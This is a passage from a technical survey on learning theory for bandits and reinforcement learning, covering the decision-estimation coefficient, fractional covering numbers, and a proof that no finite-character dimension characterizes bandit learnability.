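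The proof uses the algorithm's average distribution over decisions in the reference model. By the definition of the DEC, there is a model $M$ in which this distribution has regret at least $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the information it provides. If the total information is small, the learner cannot tell $M$ from the reference model, so it behaves the same way in $M$ and its regret is about $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$. If the information is enough to tell them apart, the regret is about $\gamma$, because each unit of information comes with $\gamma$ regret.

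In the tree with one rewarded leaf, we can compute the coefficient exactly. Include a model in which no leaf gives a reward, and take it as the reference. With $N=2^{20}$ leaves, the best distribution is uniform. It reaches the rewarded leaf with probability $1/N$, and a reward there provides the maximum information of 2, so

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=1-\frac{1+2\gamma}{N}.$$

This stays above one half until $\gamma$ reaches about 262,000. The lower bound therefore reproduces the exhaustive search, up to constants and logarithms.

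The table lists other lower bounds on regret that Foster and colleagues derive from the DEC, up to logarithms and factors of $H$.

| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Optimal order |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ unrelated arms | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Rewards linear in $d$ features | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Rewards that vary smoothly over $d$ dimensions | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ |
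| Reward given by a single ReLU unit | $2^d$ | $2^d$ |
| Reinforcement learning with few states | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Reinforcement learning with $Q^\star$ linear in $d$ features | $2^d$ | $2^d$ |
| The same with deterministic transitions | $d$ | $d$ |

The rows on linear $Q^\star$ show that the eluder dimension of a value-function class can also understate the difficulty of learning. It is only about $d$ for linear functions, but learning can still require exponentially many samples when transitions are random and realizability is the only assumption.

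Foster and colleagues show that a small eluder dimension, Bellman rank, witness rank or bilinear structure implies a small DEC, and that a small DEC, unlike these other conditions, is also necessary for low regret. For classes whose models are not too hard to estimate, regret of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 0$ is achievable exactly when $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 0$.

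Most of these results average regret over runs, which can hide rare but large losses. *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) bounds the tail of the regret distribution directly. For two arms with Gaussian noise and 10,000 rounds, its formula implies that for every algorithm there is a pair of arms on which regret reaches about 91 with probability roughly 5 percent, and a pair on which it reaches 166 with probability roughly 0.1 percent. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) continues this work with methods that do not use the DEC.

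### The cost of estimating the model

The upper bound contains $\log|\mathcal M|$ and the lower bound does not. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) removed other differences between the two by replacing the price $\gamma$ with a fixed limit on information. The constrained DEC is the smallest worst-case regret over models that satisfy

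$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\,D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi)\big)\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

The constrained coefficient considers only models that cannot be distinguished from the guess in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For any $\gamma$, the paper also constructs a class in which the original coefficient is at least of order $1/\sqrt\gamma$ and the constrained one is at most of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt\gamma$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon^2$ is far below $1/\gamma$.

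Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, restate the result in terms of sample complexity. Let $T^{\mathrm{DEC}}$ be the smallest $1/\varepsilon^2$ for which the constrained DEC is at most the target accuracy. The number of rounds that the best algorithm needs then satisfies, up to logarithms in $T$,

$$T^{\mathrm{DEC}}\ \lesssim\ \text{number of rounds}\ \lesssim\ T^{\mathrm{DEC}}\cdot\log|\mathcal M| .$$

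Neither bound is always tight. For $K$ unrelated arms, the lower bound gives the correct order. For linear rewards with $d = 100$ features and an accuracy of 0.1, $T^{\mathrm{DEC}}$ is of order 10,000, but learners need on the order of a million rounds. The number of rounds needed grows as $d^2$, with one factor of $d$ from exploration and the other from estimating $d$ unknown weights.

A variation on the clue machines shows what the DEC leaves out. It replaces the 20 clue machines with one for every subset of the binary digits. Each pays 1/2 if the winner's number has an odd number of ones in its subset and 0 otherwise. For any two candidate winners, exactly half of the clue machines would pay differently depending on which one is the winner. A learner can play the machine it guesses is the winner most of the time and a random clue machine with a probability of order $1/\gamma$. If its guess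 is wrong, the clues will reveal this quickly. The DEC is therefore at most a constant divided by $\gamma$, however many machines there are.

But identifying the winner among $N$ machines takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits, and each noisy payout provides only a limited amount of information, so the number of rounds must grow with $\log N$. The DEC does not reflect this growth. With infinitely many machines, the DEC is just as small, but no fixed number of rounds is enough. This is consistent with the learnability result, which requires a class that is not too hard to estimate.

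Foster and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces $\log|\mathcal M|$ with the logarithm of the number of candidate decisions. For $K$ arms, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$. However, the bound uses the convex hull of the model class, which contains all mixtures of its models. This weakens the bound considerably for reinforcement learning, because a mixture of MDPs is an environment that draws one of them at random at the start of each episode without revealing which. Such an environment resembles the random locks that make online learning hard for some policy classes with small spanning capacity.

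### Estimating only the value function

Many environment models can share one optimal value function. Foster and others therefore proposed an optimistic DEC in 2023, with a regret bound that contains the logarithm of the number of value functions, not the number of models. Like GOLF, the method explores through optimism.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, replaced optimism with information. Their Dig-DEC groups together models that have the same $Q^\star$ and measures information by how much an episode would change the learner's beliefs about which group contains the true model. It therefore ignores details that have no effect on $Q^\star$. Dig-DEC is never larger than the optimistic DEC, and in some constructed problems it is far smaller.

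The 2025 paper also improved the estimation step. The table compares the growth of total regret and the number of episodes needed to bring average regret down to 0.1 if all constants were 1.

| Type of problem | Optimistic DEC (2023) | Improved estimation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman errors, tested on the policy the learner plays | $T^{3/4}$ (10,000 episodes) | $T^{2/3}$ (1,000 episodes) |
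| Average Bellman errors, tested with separate exploratory actions | $T^{5/6}$ (1 million episodes) | $T^{7/9}$ (about 32,000 episodes) |
| Squared Bellman errors, with Bellman completeness | $T^{2/3}$ (1,000 episodes) | $\sqrt T$ (100 episodes) |

The last row gives the first DEC method to match GOLF's rate. It still needs Bellman completeness, so the result does not show whether realizability and coverability are enough for an online learner.

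Because Dig-DEC does not need an optimistic estimate of the reward, it also handles environments with fixed transitions and rewards that an adversary changes from episode to episode. If the rewards are linear in known features, its regret grows more slowly than $T$ even though the learner sees only the rewards of its own actions. When the features are unknown, however, its regret bound grows polynomially with the number of possible feature maps, while an earlier method's bound grows logarithmically.

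### The fractional covering number

Chen and colleagues introduced a second quantity to account for the cost of estimation. Let $L(M,\pi)=f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)$ be the shortfall of decision $\pi$ in model $M$. The fractional covering number at accuracy $\Delta$ is

$$N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)=\min_p\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \frac{1}{p\big(\{\pi:L(M,\pi)\le\Delta\}\big)} .$$

$N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ describes a learner that has to guess a decision without any data. The learner picks the best distribution to guess from, knowing that an adversary will then pick the worst model for it, and $1/N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is the resulting probability that the guess is within $\Delta$ of the best decision. If any one of $K$ arms could be the only good one, $N_{\mathrm{frac}}=K$.

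The lower bound assumes that outcomes are noisy. There must be a reference model from which every model in the class differs by a KL divergence of at most $C$ for every decision. For average rewards between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, $C=1/2$. If the learner then finds a decision within $\Delta$ of the best with probability above one half in every model, the number of rounds must satisfy

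$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\mathcal M,2\Delta)-2}{2C}.$$

The proof compares the learner with one that receives "ghost data", generated by the reference model instead of the true one. Ghost data contain no information about the true model, so the second learner succeeds with probability at most $1/N_{\mathrm{frac}}$. The KL divergence of real data from ghost data limits how much real data can raise this probability, and each round adds at most $C$ to that divergence. Classical methods, such as Fano's, require hypotheses that no single decision can satisfy together. Chen and colleagues avoid this condition by measuring how often decisions based on ghost data succeed.

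An upper bound holds as well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of a suitable algorithm over $T$ rounds is at most

$$T\Delta+O\big(\log(T/\delta)\big)\sqrt{T\,N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)} .$$

We can see why the covering number appears by drawing $3N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ decisions from the best guessing distribution. With 95 percent probability, at least one is within $\Delta$ of optimal, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can then search this finite list.

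Together the two bounds show that a bandit class with Gaussian noise is learnable exactly when $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is finite for every $\Delta>0$. But the lower bound is logarithmic in $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ and the upper bound is polynomial, and there are examples that attain each. With a million unrelated machines and one winner, a learner has to play on the order of a million times. Adding the 20 clue machines leaves $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ at $2^{20}$, because the clue machines are never close to optimal, but 2,540 plays are then enough. The covering number cannot distinguish these two problems because it depends only on which decisions are good in which models, and not on what a learner can infer from their outcomes.

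The DEC does distinguish them, so the two quantities complement each other. Chen and colleagues use both quantities to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds up to polynomial factors when the model class is convex, but classes of MDPs usually are not convex.

### What a VC-like dimension would have to be

The DEC and the fractional covering number are solutions of optimization problems over all decisions, whereas the VC dimension is a whole number that you can establish by showing a few points and functions. Whether interactive learning could have a measure of this simpler kind became a precise question in 2019, when Ben-David and colleagues defined the finite character property, which the standard dimensions share. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition to bandits.

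A dimension assigns to each function class $\mathcal F$ a whole number $\mathfrak D(\mathcal F)$ or infinity. It has finite character if, for every $d$, there is a fixed yes-or-no test, applied to a finite set of points and the finite list of patterns that the functions produce on them, such that $\mathfrak D(\mathcal F) \ge d$ exactly when some set of at least $d$ points passes. The VC dimension has finite character because $d$ points and $2^d$ functions are enough to prove that it is at least $d$. The Littlestone dimension does too, since a tree of depth $d$ has finitely many nodes, and so does the eluder dimension, since a finite sequence of points and functions is enough to prove a lower bound on it.

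Brukhim and colleagues study learners that know a class of reward functions and have to find a nearly optimal action. To characterize learnability in this setting, the dimension must also give both upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed.

### One extra action defeats every dimension

Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension with finite character can do this for bandits without noise. Their argument works for any candidate dimension $\mathfrak D$:

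1. Take a class $\mathcal F$ whose dimension is at least $d$. By finite character, a finite set $X$ of actions and the patterns of rewards on $X$ prove this.
2. Pick an action $x_0$ outside $X$. In every function of the class, change the reward of $x_0$ so that it encodes the name of the best other action. Leave all other rewards as they are.
3. The patterns on $X$ have not changed, so the dimension of the new class is still at least $d$.
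4. A learner can now query $x_0$, read off the name, and query the action with that name. The better of these two actions is optimal.

Two queries are enough for the new class, even though its dimension can be arbitrarily large. The construction needs at least as many reward values as actions, so that each action has its own code. For example, a million actions need a million values, which six decimal digits can represent. The theorem covers finite classes, so it does not depend on infinite sets.

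Finite character fails because a few actions can make the dimension large even when another action makes the problem easy. In supervised learning, a new point cannot help in this way, because the learner does not choose which points it sees and the data may come only from the hard ones.

The DEC does not have finite character. A proof that it is large has to rule out every distribution over all decisions, including those that play $x_0$. Two different noise-free rewards have a squared Hellinger distance of 2, so $x_0$ provides the maximum possible information, and adding it makes the DEC small. Brukhim and colleagues also object that the DEC's upper and lower bounds can be arbitrarily far apart and that it does not characterize which noisy bandit classes are learnable, and the clue machines illustrate both problems.

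The fractional covering number is also a minimum over all distributions, and its lower bound requires noise. Noise of variance 1 obscures the code in the reward of $x_0$, so the two-query strategy no longer works. Brukhim and colleagues describe classes that can be learned with a single query without noise but cannot be learned at all when the noise has variance 1.

Spanning capacity does behave like a dimension, since $n$ policies and one deterministic environment are enough to prove that it is at least $n$. The impossibility theorem does not apply to it because the theorem concerns a different problem. In the spanning capacity setting, the learner has a class of policies but no knowledge of the rewards, and the guarantee has to hold in every environment. An action that reveals the best policy in one environment need not do so in another.

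### Learnability and the axioms of mathematics

Hanneke and Yang had found a stranger obstacle in 2023, a class of noise-free reward functions whose learnability depends on the size of the continuum, the set of all real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not settle how large the continuum is compared with other infinite sets, so they do not settle whether this class is learnable. Its learnability is therefore independent of ZFC. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) defines a statement as independent of the axioms when neither it nor its negation follows from them. Ben-David and colleagues had proved the first result of this kind in 2019, for a different learning problem.

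Such a class must be infinite, since a learner could try every action in a finite set. Independence alone also does not rule out a useful dimension. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that learnability can be undecidable even in binary classification, where the VC dimension characterizes it. In such cases the dimension is well defined, but no proof can establish whether it is finite. The 2022 paper shows that, for a broad kind of computable family of classes, no computer program can decide which members are learnable, whatever the notion of learnability. The argument of Brukhim and colleagues avoids these questions because it applies even to classes whose learnability has a simple proof.

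### Queries, computation and regret

The number of queries also does not measure how much computation the learner needs. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class in which two queries always suffice to find the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. A learner can still efficiently find a function in this class that fits its data, so the difficulty does not come from empirical risk minimization. E2D's regret bound similarly omits the computation needed to solve a min-max problem in every round.

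They also prove that an algorithm with the optimal number of queries, $d$, must have regret proportional to $d$, which is not the lowest possible regret over a run of that length. So no single algorithm can achieve both the fewest queries and the least regret. The conflict seems to arise because playing the clue machines is the quickest way to find the winner, but every such play earns at most half of what the winner would.
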